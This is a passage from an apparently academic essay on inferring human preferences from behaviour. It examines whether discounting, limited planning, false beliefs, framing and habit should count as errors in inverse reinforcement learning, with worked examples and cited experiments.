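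The 2016 optimal agent would buy the membership and exercise, as the resolute agent does, because the undiscounted total is −1 − 16 + 30 = 13. If the final benefit were 24 instead of 30, buying and exercising would be worth −1 − 8 + 8 = −1 at the start, with discounting. The resolute, naive and sophisticated agents would then all go home at once, without breaking a plan or making a false prediction. The 2016 standard would still count all three as wrong, because the undiscounted total is +7. The only error it could be counting is that they care less about later rewards.

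### The same curve without impatience

So far the curve has described how much a person cares about the future. It could also describe how likely she thinks the future is to arrive. If some mishap occurs at a constant rate λ and destroys the reward, the probability that the reward survives to time t is e^(−λt), and a person who weights rewards by this probability discounts exponentially. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, considers someone who does not know λ. Suppose that her uncertainty about it follows an exponential distribution with mean k. She then averages the survival probability over all the rates she considers possible:

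∫ (1/k) e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where λ runs from zero to infinity. The result is exactly the hyperbolic weight in the 2016 model, from a person who has no objection to waiting. The curve flattens because a reward that survives for a long time has probably been safe all along. With k = 1, a reward four steps away has a weight of 0.2. If she knew for certain that λ was 1, its weight would be only 0.018.

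Dasgupta and Maskin explain in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* why such a person should still keep to her plans. As time passes without a mishap, she learns that the risk is lower than she feared and becomes more patient. The updating rule, which *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) states for a wider family of beliefs, lowers a mean rate of k to k/(1 + kt) after t safe steps. Suppose the woman at lunch has k = 1 because she is unsure of the risk. After three safe steps she is next to the donut shop with k = 1/4. The donut is now worth 10/1.25 − 6/1.5 = 4.00 to her, and the café 2/1.75 + 8/2 = 5.14. Both values have grown fourfold since the start, so she still prefers the café and walks on to it, as the resolute agent would.

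If her discount curve comes from uncertain risk, her discounting is mistaken only if her beliefs about the risk are false. Someone in her place who knew the true rate of mishaps would still discount, at that rate. A researcher who sets k to zero would treat her as if every reward were certain to arrive.

Dasgupta and Maskin describe another kind of uncertainty that does produce reversals, and under which reversing is the better choice. A blackbird can watch a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries offer more food but will probably ripen later, and either crop might ripen early. At first, the chance of an early crop helps make the blackberries the better choice. As time passes and nothing ripens, that chance shrinks, which lowers the expected value of the blackberries more because they offer more food. At some point the bird does better by switching to the raspberries. An observer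 who ignored the uncertain timing would see a bird abandon the larger reward as the smaller one came near. On this account, an error occurs only when an animal or a person has the same urge to switch in a situation where the timing is different, such as an experiment with fixed delays.

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, derive the hyperbolic curve for agents who are perfectly patient but forecast badly. (They call this myopia, although nothing limits how many steps ahead the agents plan.) When such an agent imagines a future reward, she gets a noisy impression of its value, and the noise grows in proportion to the delay. She knows this, so she combines the impression with what rewards of that kind are usually worth. If they are usually worth about 0, her estimate of a reward u at delay t is on average

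u / (1 + αt)

where α is the variance that each step adds to the noise, divided by the variance in the rewards themselves. With α = 1, the café's delayed +8, seen from seven steps away, looks like +1.

Because her forecasts improve as rewards get closer, this agent reverses her plans as a naive hyperbolic discounter does. But she has no wish to bind herself, since her later self will know more. Schilbach's drivers, who paid for a restriction, do not fit this account well. Gabaix and Laibson cite better evidence for it from Blanchard and Hayden (2015), whose monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10 per cent per second in an abstract computer task but very little in a foraging task with the same timing. It is hard to see why the animals' patience would differ so much between the two tasks, but they may well have understood foraging better.

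The error here is ignorance, and Gabaix and Laibson say that such discounting should carry no weight in judging what is good for the agent. With full information, the woman at lunch would choose by the undiscounted totals, so this account best supports the 2016 standard. It does not support letting early plans overrule later choices, because the woman can forecast both meals better when she is one step from the donut shop than she could when she set out.

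People may also produce the curve by getting the arithmetic wrong. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this by removing the delay. They asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and immediate payments that the experimenters first shrank by 4 per cent a given number of times. Shrunk 12 times, $50 is worth about $30.60, however impatient the recipient is. Participants received real money for some of their choices about shrunken payments, so mistakes could cost them money. Their choices about delayed payments were hypothetical.

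The hyperbolic pattern appeared in both tasks. Participants valued payments too low after a few rounds of shrinking and too high after many. With real delays, the annual rate of impatience implied by their choices fell by 5.6 percentage points for each additional year. With shrinking and no delay, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 rounds, which is 86 per cent as much. When Enke and colleagues fitted the economists' formula to the task without delays, they obtained a β of 0.85, which a researcher would normally take as strong evidence of present bias. People who misjudged the shrunken payments tended to make similar choices about the delayed ones (correlation 0.34).

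In another experiment, Enke and colleagues asked 645 people how certain they were of their own valuations and gave them some of the choices twice. When people expressed no doubt and chose consistently, impatience declined with delay only a tenth as strongly as in the other decisions. Enke and colleagues infer that valuation errors account for at least 90 per cent of the decline. This comparison is weaker evidence than the task without delays, because people who are sure of their answers may differ from others in other ways, including their preferences.

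These experiments mostly concern money, and O'Donoghue and Rabin stress that choices about when to receive money are a poor guide to how people weigh pleasures over time. A person who can borrow and save should take whichever payment leaves her richer, however impatient she is, and spend the money when she likes. Enke and colleagues also ran a treatment with food delivery vouchers, and again found the pattern strongest among people who doubted their own valuations. They note that complexity does not distort a different test of present bias, in which a researcher postpones both payments by the same amount and checks whether people change their minds. Difficult arithmetic can therefore explain much of the curve's shape without explaining why someone who set out for the café stops at the donut shop.

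When arithmetic is the cause, people err in applying their discount rate, but they may still have one. Enke and colleagues chose the 4 per cent shrinkage to match the monthly discounting they had estimated from participants' choices about real delays. Correcting only the arithmetic could therefore leave a person who steadily discounts money by about 39 per cent a year. To reach the optimal agent of the 2016 paper, a researcher would also have to remove this discounting, and would need a different argument for doing so.

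## Short planning horizons and limited computation counted as error

A person may also neglect later rewards because she has not worked out that they are coming. If she plans only a few steps ahead, anything further off has no influence on her choice, however much she would care about it if she thought of it. Researchers usually exclude this limit from their account of what she wants, as they do with k. But a limit on calculation differs from a weight on outcomes, so excluding it needs a separate justification.

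### A cutoff in place of a curve

Evans and his co-authors describe the simplest planner of this kind in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, where they call it reward-myopic. With d again standing for delay, its expected utility is

EU(s, a, d) = w(d) × U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

where w(d) is 1 up to step n and 0 after that. The agent finds the best plan for the steps it considers, takes the first step, and plans again with the cutoff one step further on. This saves a great deal of work. With three possible actions at every step, there are 81 sequences of four actions and 59,049 sequences of ten. The method does well when good short-term choices lead to good long-term results. It does badly on a mountain, where the climb gets steadily more tiring until the summit.

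The woman at lunch shows how a cutoff and a discount curve can lead to the same choice. She is one step from the donut shop, and we can compare hyperbolic discounting at k = 1 with a horizon of n = 3:

| Outcome | Delay | Utility | Discounted value | Value with the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut, on arrival | 1 | +10 | 5.0 | 10 |
| Donut, afterwards | 2 | −6 | −2.0 | −6 |
| Café, on arrival | 3 | +2 | 0.5 | 2 |
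| Café, afterwards | 4 | +8 | 1.6 | 0 |

The donut scores higher than the café, by 3.0 to 2.1 with discounting and by 4 to 2 with the cutoff. But the discounter has already considered how good she will feel after the café and counts it as 1.6, whereas the short-sighted planner has not considered it. If a friend mentions that feeling, the discounter learns nothing new, but the planner's total for the café rises from 2 to 10 and she walks on to the café.

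The two also behave differently over the whole walk. A naive discounter sets out for the café but stops for a donut, which no value of n would make this woman do. If n is 7 or more, she considers everything from the start and goes to the café. If n is between 4 and 6, she sets out for the donut but changes her mind on the way, once the café's +8 falls within her horizon. When each option brings a single reward, a fixed cutoff can only make a person switch from the sooner reward to a larger, later one, while hyperbolic discounting makes people switch in the other direction.

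A limit on calculation can change an agent's choice even when delays stay the same. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) describes an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to find. In another maze, the best routes are the same length as before, but the route to the orange star is harder to work out, and the agent goes to the blue star. A discount curve would give the same choice in both mazes because the delays are the same. If the agent's search ability is the obstacle, a hint about the first turn should be enough to send it to the orange star.

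Gabaix and Laibson predict that the patient but inaccurate forecasters in their model will seem less impatient when they have more experience or more time to think, and more impatient when they are distracted.

### Liking the familiar, or failing to explore

A short horizon can also make a person seem to like a familiar option more than she does. In an example from the online book, a person chooses repeatedly between two options. One always gives chocolate. The other gives champagne every time or nothing every time, and she thinks there is a 0.3 probability that it is the kind that gives champagne. Champagne is worth 20 to her, and the researcher wants to infer c, the value of chocolate.

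With N choices left, someone who plans to the end will try the unknown option if

0.3 × 20N + 0.7 × (N − 1)c > Nc

because a bad result costs her only one chocolate, while a good one gives her champagne from then on. With ten choices left, she will try it unless chocolate is worth more than 16.2. Someone who considers only the next choice keeps to chocolate whenever it is worth more than 6, however many choices remain. A first choice of chocolate could therefore come from a person who values it at 17 or from a short-sighted person who values it at 7. (She may also think champagne less likely than the researcher supposes.)

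Evans and his co-authors compared two models of such a person. The model that assumed full planning inferred a higher value for chocolate as the number of choices increased. The model that allowed a short horizon could attribute some of her caution to that horizon, so its estimates diverged from the first model's. Because the choices were simulated, the comparison shows how much the assumption matters but not which model fits people better.

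The second variety, the update-myopic agent, counts every future reward but assumes that it will stop learning after a few steps. Suppose a visitor to a foreign city knows of a restaurant worth 3. Further away are two neighbouring restaurants, one worth 5 and the other 0, and she can tell which is which by looking inside. If she expects to look, she values the trip at slightly less than 5 because of the longer walk. If she assumes that she will stop learning before she gets there, she values the trip at 2.5, as if she had to pick between the two at random, and goes to the restaurant she knows.

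Like the naive gym member, she wrongly predicts her own behavior, because she would look through the windows when she got there. This kind of planning does little harm in simpler problems. Evans and his co-authors report that it performs well in repeated choices between uncertain options, and they cite research in which it fitted human choices well.

### Plans from a limited search

A cutoff on rewards is a poor model of people who pursue distant goals. If the only reward is twenty steps away and the cutoff n is 5, the planner has no reason to go in one direction rather than another. People often plan a few steps towards something far off and work out the rest later. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) therefore limit the planner's search and leave the goal at its full value.

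In one of their puzzles, an agent wants one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent explores possible situations one at a time, choosing each with probability

P(s) ∝ exp(−(c(s) + h(s)) / γ)

Here c(s) is the cost of reaching the situation, h(s) is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the gem, and γ sets how random the search is. When the agent has used up its search budget, it carries out the plan it has so far, then plans again. The budget is random. It equals the number of successes before the r-th failure in a series of trials that each succeed with probability q. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, the values in the main tests, the agent explores 38 situations on average, in a puzzle with about 100,000. Because the distance estimate ignores locked doors, the agent may use its only key on the nearest door and then find that it needed the key elsewhere.

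Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested whether their limited-search method could identify the goal from part of a path. After three quarters of the path, it ranked the true goal first in 74 per cent of the gem puzzles and 91 per cent of the puzzles in which an agent spells a word with blocks. Standard Bayesian IRL with softmax noise scored 33 and 56 per cent, mainly because its calculations often failed to finish in so large a space. When the researchers concentrated those calculations on the situations that actually occurred, it scored 80 and 96 per cent. Much of the limited-search method's advantage therefore came from needing less computation. The imperfect paths also came from the same kind of planner that the method assumes. On paths from five human volunteers, the method identified the goal 79 per cent of the time in the gem puzzle and 73 per cent in the word puzzle.

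The methods differ most clearly when a plan fails. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) used the same kind of planner and added mistakes in carrying out actions and, in the word puzzle, misspelled goals. In one animation, the agent opens the first door on the way to the red gem with a key it should have saved, and so locks itself out. The 18 people in the analysis recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the door opened, although they knew the agent could no longer reach it. The limited-search model also identified the red gem as the goal. The softmax model lowered the probability of the red gem and favoured the yellow one, which the agent could reach without a key.

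Over all 16 gem animations, the limited-search model's probabilities correlated with people's judgements at 0.87. In the word puzzle, with 27 people, the correlation was 0.86. But the softmax model also matched people well on the planning mistakes in the word puzzle, probably because the agent could undo them in one or two moves, so they looked like ordinary noise.

These experiments are good evidence about how people interpret failure, but weaker evidence that the interpretation is right, because the researchers decided in advance what the agent wanted and designed its mistakes. They also allowed few possible goals. In the gem puzzle, an observer could choose among three gems but could not conclude that the agent liked opening doors or had lost interest in gems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that machines will learn not to treat a person's failure to reach a goal as evidence that she never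 wanted it. This approach is sound for someone who locks herself out of her house, but less safe when the person may have given up on the goal.

### Inferring how much someone thought

Jacob and colleagues treat the amount of calculation as an unknown and infer it along with the goals. They let each person's budget vary from one decision to the next and average over the possible budgets:

P(action) = Σ P(budget) × P(action | goals, budget)

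The sum takes little computation for planning methods that improve an answer step by step, because a search to depth 20 passes through every shallower depth.

Jacob and colleagues first tested their method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits of unknown value. The agents searched to depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20, which the method recovered almost perfectly. It predicted 44 per cent of the agents' next moves, against 20 per cent for a model with softmax noise. They suggest that the remaining prediction errors came entirely from wrong estimates of the exits' values. So even with simulated agents whose way of planning the researchers knew, the method inferred search depth more accurately than preferences.

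The second test used 46,994 rounds of a game in which one person describes a colour so that another can pick it out of three. The budget was the number of times the speaker reasoned about how the listener would interpret the words. Speakers seemed to reason this way only in the hardest rounds, and the weakest players did not seem to do it at all. The inferred budgets hardly improved prediction, though. A model without any such reasoning identified the colour 83.3 per cent of the time. Inferring budgets by skill raised accuracy to 84.0 per cent, while inferring them by difficulty lowered it to 82.7 per cent.

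The third test was human chess. Jacob and colleagues trained a neural network on about 6 million moves, then used about 75,000 more to infer how many positions players examined before moving. The inferred number rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. The model predicted the next move correctly 42.1 per cent of the time without search, 43.6 per cent with a fixed amount of search, and about 44.2 per cent with the inferred amounts. The improvement is small, but it is hard to see why more time would raise the inferred number unless players were calculating more.

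### The chess player who misses a mate

Suppose a chess player can force mate in three moves, but she looks only two moves ahead and takes a rook instead. Almost anyone who knows chess would say she wanted to win and missed the mate. An observer who assumed she had calculated everything would instead conclude that she preferred the rook to the win, or that she chose at random.

Taking a rook when mate is available is a much better case for treating a deviation as error than eating the donut is. The woman at lunch would give up a pleasure by walking on to the café. The chess player would lose nothing she cares about by giving mate instead, because the rook is worth having only if it helps her win. She would also accept the correction immediately, by the same standard she used when she took the rook, so nobody has to decide whether her preferences in the morning or in the evening should take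 priority.

The argument depends on her trying to win. A father who lets his daughter beat him may see the mate and avoid it. Jacob and colleagues assume, rather than infer, that every player wants to win, so their model could explain his moves only as shallow search or chance. Their chess results therefore support the claim that players differ in how much they calculate, but cannot show that a missed mate was a mistake. We know that it was from what we know about chess and from what players say when shown the mate.

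### When more planning is not worth it

Treating a short horizon as error assumes that the person would want the result of longer planning, but planning takes time and effort. Suppose the woman one step from the donut shop could pause to think one step further, losing 1 point for the time and effort. This time she would discover the café's +8 and gain 6, but she cannot know that in advance. If only one such pause in ten leads to a gain of 6 and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.6, less than the point she loses by pausing. She is right not to pause, even though she ends up with the worse lunch. A researcher can still infer that she would like the café better, but has no grounds for saying that she planned badly.

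Alanqary and colleagues accept that planning only a few steps ahead is often a sensible use of limited resources. Their model represents the effort of thinking only through the search budget, which makes very long plans unlikely, and not as part of what the agent wants. It therefore represents a person who cannot plan further and a person who would rather not as the same agent with the same budget. If the modeller instead included the effort of thinking in U, as one could include Fred's cravings, an optimal agent with the same U would sometimes stop planning early too, so stopping early would no longer count as a deviation.

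The experiments give some evidence that people choose how much to plan. The speakers in the colour game reasoned about their listeners when the colours were hard to tell apart, and otherwise used the obvious word, which was usually good enough. The chess players seemed to search more against stronger opponents, but this may partly reflect their own skill, since players often meet opponents of about their own strength. If people partly choose their planning budget, a researcher who discards it as a limitation also discards a preference about how to use their attention.

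A person may also decline to plan because she enjoys not planning. The visitor who eats at the first pleasant place she passes might be glad to hear that a much better restaurant is round the corner, but that doesn't mean she wants to spend the afternoon working out where to eat. An assistant that treats her short horizon as an error could reasonably tell her about the restaurant, but would be wrong to organise her day around finding it.

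It is also unclear how much further ahead a person should plan. A chess game ends with a result that both players recognise, so once a deeper search finds a forced win, searching further cannot overturn it. Most decisions have no such end point, and each further step of planning may reverse the previous conclusion. The optimal agent avoids this problem by planning to the end of the episode, but the modeller decides where the episode ends.

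Removing the cutoff can also change the preferences a researcher attributes to the agent. The woman who discounts steadily also takes the donut when she is one step from the shop. If the researcher's model has a cutoff but no discount factor, a horizon of n = 3 will fit that choice. The researcher who then removes the cutoff will infer that she wants the café. But she has already considered everything that happens after both meals, so more planning would not change her choice.

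## False beliefs counted as error

A person who plans well can still make mistakes because she has false beliefs. She might walk to a shop that has closed, or press a button that does something she did not expect. She never wanted to stand outside a closed shop, so leaving such mistakes out of an account of what she wants seems harmless. To do so, however, a researcher first has to distinguish false beliefs from unusual desires, which can produce the same behavior, and then decide which beliefs are false.

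### The closed noodle shop

In the 2016 model, a false belief about the world can enter only through p(s), the probabilities the agent starts with. Evans and colleagues illustrate this with Beth's long route to the vegetarian café, which passes a noodle shop. Suppose the noodle shop is closed and an observer doesn't know whether Beth knew. She may have set out for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café. This explanation requires that she strongly believed the shop was open and had a high utility for noodles. If she thought the shop was closed, her walk isn't evidence of how much she likes noodles.

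Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain this path without telling them what the walker knew or liked. To compare the answers with their model, they classed an agent as falsely believing that the shop was open if it gave this a probability above 0.85, a cut-off they chose themselves rather than one the model inferred. False belief rated higher than time inconsistency as an explanation, because avoiding temptation accounts for the path only within a narrow range of utilities. A walk that looks like a struggle to resist donuts may therefore show only that the walker likes noodles and doesn't know the shop is closed.

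The modelled agent always updates its starting belief correctly, so a person who ignores evidence can distort the inferred utilities. Suppose she starts out 90 per cent sure that the shop is open, then passes a sign that is ten times as likely to be there if the shop is closed as if it is open. Bayes' rule lowers her confidence to about 47 per cent. If she ignores the sign and walks on as eagerly as before, the model can fit her behaviour with a starting belief of about 0.99, or by raising her utility for noodles from 10 to 19, which misrepresents her failure to update as a stronger desire for noodles.

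### How belief and desire trade off

Suppose a closed shop is worth nothing to her. If noodles are worth 10 and she thinks the shop is open with probability 0.9, the trip is worth 9. If noodles are worth 30 and she thinks the shop is open with probability 0.3, the trip is also worth 9. An observer who sees how far she will walk can work out the product of the two numbers, but not either number on its own.

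Other observations can separate them. If each woman can see that the noodle shop is open and that there is a café worth 20 next door, the first eats at the café and the second has noodles. They also differ in how much they value finding out whether the noodle shop is open. Suppose there is a café worth 5 near home, and anyone who walks to a closed noodle shop goes without lunch. Phoning ahead would let either woman choose the café on days when the noodle shop is closed, which is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 to the first and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 to the second. If the trouble of calling counts as −1, only the second woman calls.

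Both tests assume that the café is worth the same whether or not the noodle shop is open. Decision theorists call the difficulty with this assumption the problem of state-dependent utility. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage showed how consistent choices could reveal both a person's probabilities and her utilities if each outcome has the same value for her in every state of the world. Aumann objected in a 1971 letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose beloved wife faces a dangerous operation. The man would rather bet $100 on her survival than on a fair coin, even if he thinks she has a 50% chance, because the money would mean little to him if she died. An observer who assumed that money had a constant value would conclude that he thought she would probably survive.

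The arithmetic is short. The expected utility of an option x is the sum of p(s) × u(x, s) over the possible states. For any positive weights w(s) that keep the probabilities adding up to 1, replace

p(s) with p(s) × w(s), and u(x, s) with u(x, s) / w(s)

Each product of probability and value stays the same, so every choice does too. The woman gives the noodle shop a 0.3 probability of being open and values noodles at 30 and the café at 20. She behaves exactly like someone who puts that probability at 0.9, values noodles at 10, and values the café at 6.7 if the noodle shop is open and 140 if it is closed. Hardly anyone's liking for a café depends on a noodle shop in this way, so a researcher can reasonably rule out the second description. Ruling out the husband's attitude to money would be less reasonable.

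### Learning what people believe

There is experimental evidence that people's beliefs about how the world works affect the feedback that machines use to learn preferences. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, had 211 people help a cartoon elf plan a route to a cookie across a grid with holes. Everyone had the same goal. A random half read that the ground was stable, and the others read that the elf could slip into a hole from any adjacent tile. Participants chose between routes, corrected them, or placed obstacles to block them, but never saw the elf move.

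The warning shifted all three kinds of feedback towards routes that kept away from the holes. Shaheen and colleagues could attribute about 0.59 standard deviations of this shift on grassy maps, and 0.33 on icy ones, to participants' ratings of the danger. The instructions also had an effect that these ratings did not explain, so some participants may have favoured those routes because they thought the warning was suggesting it. In either case, a researcher who assumed that everyone held the same beliefs about the ground would have inferred that people with the same goal differed in how much they minded long walks.

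One way to break the trade-off is to observe people when their goal is already known. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, use this to learn what people believe about how a system responds to their actions. In their model, the value of an action is

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where R is the reward, V the value of what follows, γ a steady discount factor, and E an average over the next situations the person expects. Standard IRL takes those expectations to be correct and solves for R. Reddy and colleagues supply R and solve for the expectations, then use these to interpret the person's behaviour in tasks where the goal is unknown. A single known task is not enough, because a person who believed that every button led straight to the target might press any of them. They therefore use several tasks, and sometimes also assume that the person's beliefs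 are not too far from the truth.

In a test of the method, 12 people played a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. They played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant program then replaced each key press with the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. Players landed far more often and crashed less. On a scale of 1 to 7, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

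This is good evidence that the players welcomed the correction, but weaker evidence that they held a false belief. Someone who understands the physics but cannot react in time might play the same way. Reddy and colleagues point out that people who know how a system works may still plan with a simpler version because the real one takes too much computation, in which case the error comes from limited calculation. They tested the inference of unknown rewards only with simulated users, who had the buttons mixed up. Standard IRL failed to recover what these users wanted, while IRL with the learned beliefs succeeded. A method that inferred rewards and beliefs together beat chance but did much worse than IRL with the learned beliefs.

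An unmodelled false belief sometimes causes only a small error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated people who underestimated how often they would go off course. The error was small when their behaviour differed little from what the researcher's model predicted, and generally grew with that difference.

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, infer rewards and beliefs together from people's ratings of a robot. In their user study, a robot fetches coffee in all weathers. An umbrella keeps the robot dry but may make it spill the coffee. Twelve people rated a humanoid robot and another 12 rated a mobile robot of a different design, each from the same seven demonstrations. Beforehand, the humanoid's group thought spills with the umbrella were more likely than the other group did (3.58 against 2.92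 on a five-point scale), although Gong and Zhang had made the humanoid less likely to spill. The humanoid's group also cared more about the robot getting wet (3.67 against 2.83).

Gong and Zhang's method correctly inferred that people cared more about the humanoid getting wet. When the researchers reran it assuming that everyone knew the true risk of spills, it gave the opposite result. The study is small, and its only measure of what people wanted was their answer to one question. Gong and Zhang also concede that other combinations of reward and belief could explain the same ratings, so the result depends partly on their starting assumptions.

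Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, have people compare short clips of behaviour. They assume that a person scores a clip by

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)

where r is the reward at each step shown and V is how well she expects things to go after the clip ends. A chess player may prefer a clip in which her side captures the queen because she thinks it leads to a win. With V in the model, a researcher can attribute her choice to that expectation and need not infer that she values queens for their own sake. If both clips end in the same situation, V cancels out and only the rewards affect her choice.

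Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain assumptions, the inferred r matches her long-run preferences even if her expectations are false. They illustrate this with two simulated people who want a robot to reach the same corner of a grid. One of them wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other. After about 15,000 comparisons, the method recovered the shared goal from either person's choices with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

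Clips make the separation easier because they show outcomes as well as actions. But the result depends on people scoring clips the way the formula assumes. If they instead use their false beliefs to judge how good each move was, r will reflect those beliefs. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) extends the general approach to people who supervise AI systems, where the relevant beliefs are about what the AI did. Someone who approves a program because she wrongly thinks it passed its tests wants a working program. A developer who ignored her belief would infer that she likes the program she approved.

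### When she would accept the correction

The woman at the noodle shop is the easiest case to defend. If someone tells her that the shop has closed, she will change her route at once and won't feel overruled. In his thesis, Evans distinguishes basic preferences from derived ones, where a person wants something only because of what it leads to. Her preference for that street was derived from her liking for noodles and her belief that the shop was open. Correcting the belief removes her reason for the walk but doesn't change her liking for noodles.

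Still, the 2016 model's optimal agent has full knowledge, which is a much higher standard than having sensible beliefs. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it has a utility of −1, getting soaked has a utility of −10, and the chance of rain is 0.3. Taking the umbrella is the right decision, because leaving it at home has an expected utility of −3. If the day turns out dry, the fully informed agent would have left it at home, so her choice departs from the standard even though she can't reasonably be faulted for it.

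### Who decides what is true

A false belief is one that disagrees with the world as the researcher has described it. Gong and Zhang designed the humanoid in their study to spill less, so participants who expected otherwise were wrong. Outside the laboratory, the researcher's description may itself be wrong. Suppose the woman knows that the noodle shop still serves regulars at the back door. A researcher with an out-of-date map may correctly infer that she likes noodles, but an assistant that relied on the same map would send her somewhere else.

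The problem is harder when researcher and subject disagree about something that neither can easily check. For example, a woman might fast because she believes that God requires it. A modeller who doesn't share her faith could treat the fast as the result of a false belief and infer that she would really rather eat, while one who shares it would find no error. Both models could fit her behaviour equally well, so the fit can't settle whether her belief is false. A more cautious modeller might leave her belief uncorrected and report what she wants given her faith, but this gives up the full-knowledge standard for the beliefs that matter most to her.

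### Beliefs that people value and facts they avoid

People sometimes prefer not to know. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, studied people at risk of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness. A genetic test predicts the disease perfectly and costs little, yet few people at risk take it before they have symptoms. Untested people are optimistic about their health and make decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not carry the disease, while people who know they have it decide quite differently.

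The 2016 model handles refusal of the test badly. An agent that updates correctly and does not discount never expects to lose by learning something for free, since it can still act as it would have without the information. (A sophisticated discounter may have a reason to refuse if the news would tempt her later self.) The modeller can attribute the refusal to noise or add a dislike of the test to U. But the person may value the hope itself, and U has no term for what she believes. Oster and colleagues favour an explanation in which people enjoy hopeful expectations now and accept somewhat worse decisions in exchange.

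On that account, the optimism is false for some of them and also part of what they want. A researcher who asks what they would choose if they knew the truth has removed something they were protecting. Their optimism is still open to objection, because a person who plans for a long retirement she will not have may leave her family worse off, and she might regret that. But anyone who objects on this ground is weighing one of her wants against another, and no longer treating her belief as a simple mistake. Less serious examples are common. A reader of detective novels doesn't want to know who did it before the last chapter, and an agent with full knowledge would have no reason to open the book.

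### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers have tried to specify which informed preferences should count. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton asks what Lonnie would want his actual self to want if he had complete knowledge of his body and circumstances. The answer is clear liquids. Railton frames the question as one of advice because a fully informed person's wishes for himself may be of little use to someone who lacks his knowledge. For instance, a fully informed Lonnie would not want a guidebook for himself, but he could see that the actual Lonnie needs one.

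Lonnie needs to know only a few facts about dehydration, but choosing a career or a way of life may require knowing what each option is like to live through. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that nobody could hold all of this knowledge at once. For example, someone who already knows many other ways of living cannot find out what life is like for an Amish person who knows of no alternative. She might live that life first, forget it before trying the next, and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel doubts that she could then compare the lives fairly.

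Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds that living through many lives would change a person's character, which shapes what strikes her as important. The informed adviser may therefore care about different things than the actual person, who can reasonably ask why the adviser's opinion should settle what is good for her. A defender of Railton could reply that we need only the facts that bear on the choice at hand. This reply works well for Lonnie's milk, but it is less convincing when the relevant facts include what it is like to be a parent or to lose one's faith.

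When the agent in the 2016 model learns something, p(s) changes and U stays the same, so information can correct its beliefs but never change what it cares about. Suppose a man who enjoys cheap chicken sees a film about how farms raise the birds and stops buying it. One researcher may think he always cared about animals and had a false belief about farms, while another may think the film gave him a new concern. Only the first account fits a model with a fixed U. If the second is true, a researcher who uses that model will wrongly infer that the man already had this concern before the film, and an assistant that acted on that inference would have denied him a dinner he wanted.

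## What is left in the utility function and respected

The 2016 model has no dedicated component for many influences on choice, including the film about chicken farms, framing, habit, addiction, spite and a wish for variety. An influence that the model's builder has not named as a bias may end up in U, where it is respected as a preference. It may also end up in the softmax noise or in the component for some other bias, in which case the researcher discards it without having considered it.

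### Where unnamed influences end up

Evans and colleagues mention framing effects as a cause of suboptimal choices but do not model them. Suppose a shop labels the same yoghurt "95 per cent fat-free" on some days and "5 per cent fat" on others. A woman buys it nine times in ten under the first label and one time in ten under the second. If the modeller leaves out the label, U can give the yoghurt only one value. When the shop uses the labels equally often, she buys the yoghurt half the time, so the model infers that she is indifferent and chooses at random. When the shop uses the "fat-free" label on four days out of five, she buys it 74 per cent of the time, and the model infers that she mildly prefers buying it, with a utility difference of ln(0.74/0.26)/α, or about 1.05/α. If the modeller includes the label, U will assign the yoghurt a higher value than not buying it under one label and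 a lower value under the other, and a researcher who reads U as her preferences will respect both.

Inverse planning usually treats a wish for variety as noise. If a diner strictly alternates between the café and the donut shop, her choices are easy to predict. But U in the 2016 model gives each restaurant a fixed utility that doesn't depend on what she ate yesterday, so the best fit rates the two equally and gives each a probability of one half at every lunch. The researcher then discards as error a wish that the diner would surely defend.

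Leaving a real preference out of the utility function can raise the estimate of k, the discount rate. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people two lunches at the café, followed by either Alice's path to the donut shop or Beth's long route. They rated temptation as a better explanation than a wish for variety or a simple liking for donuts or long walks. But if Alice did decide on the way that she wanted a change, the model would have to treat her as a naive discounter or as very noisy.

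Habit can look like a preference or a false belief. A man who keeps buying the coffee his former flatmate chose, out of habit, will seem to prefer it to every other coffee in the shop. If he turns into the street where he used to work, stops and walks back, the 2016 model can explain the detour as a false belief that his office was still there, even though he was just not paying attention.

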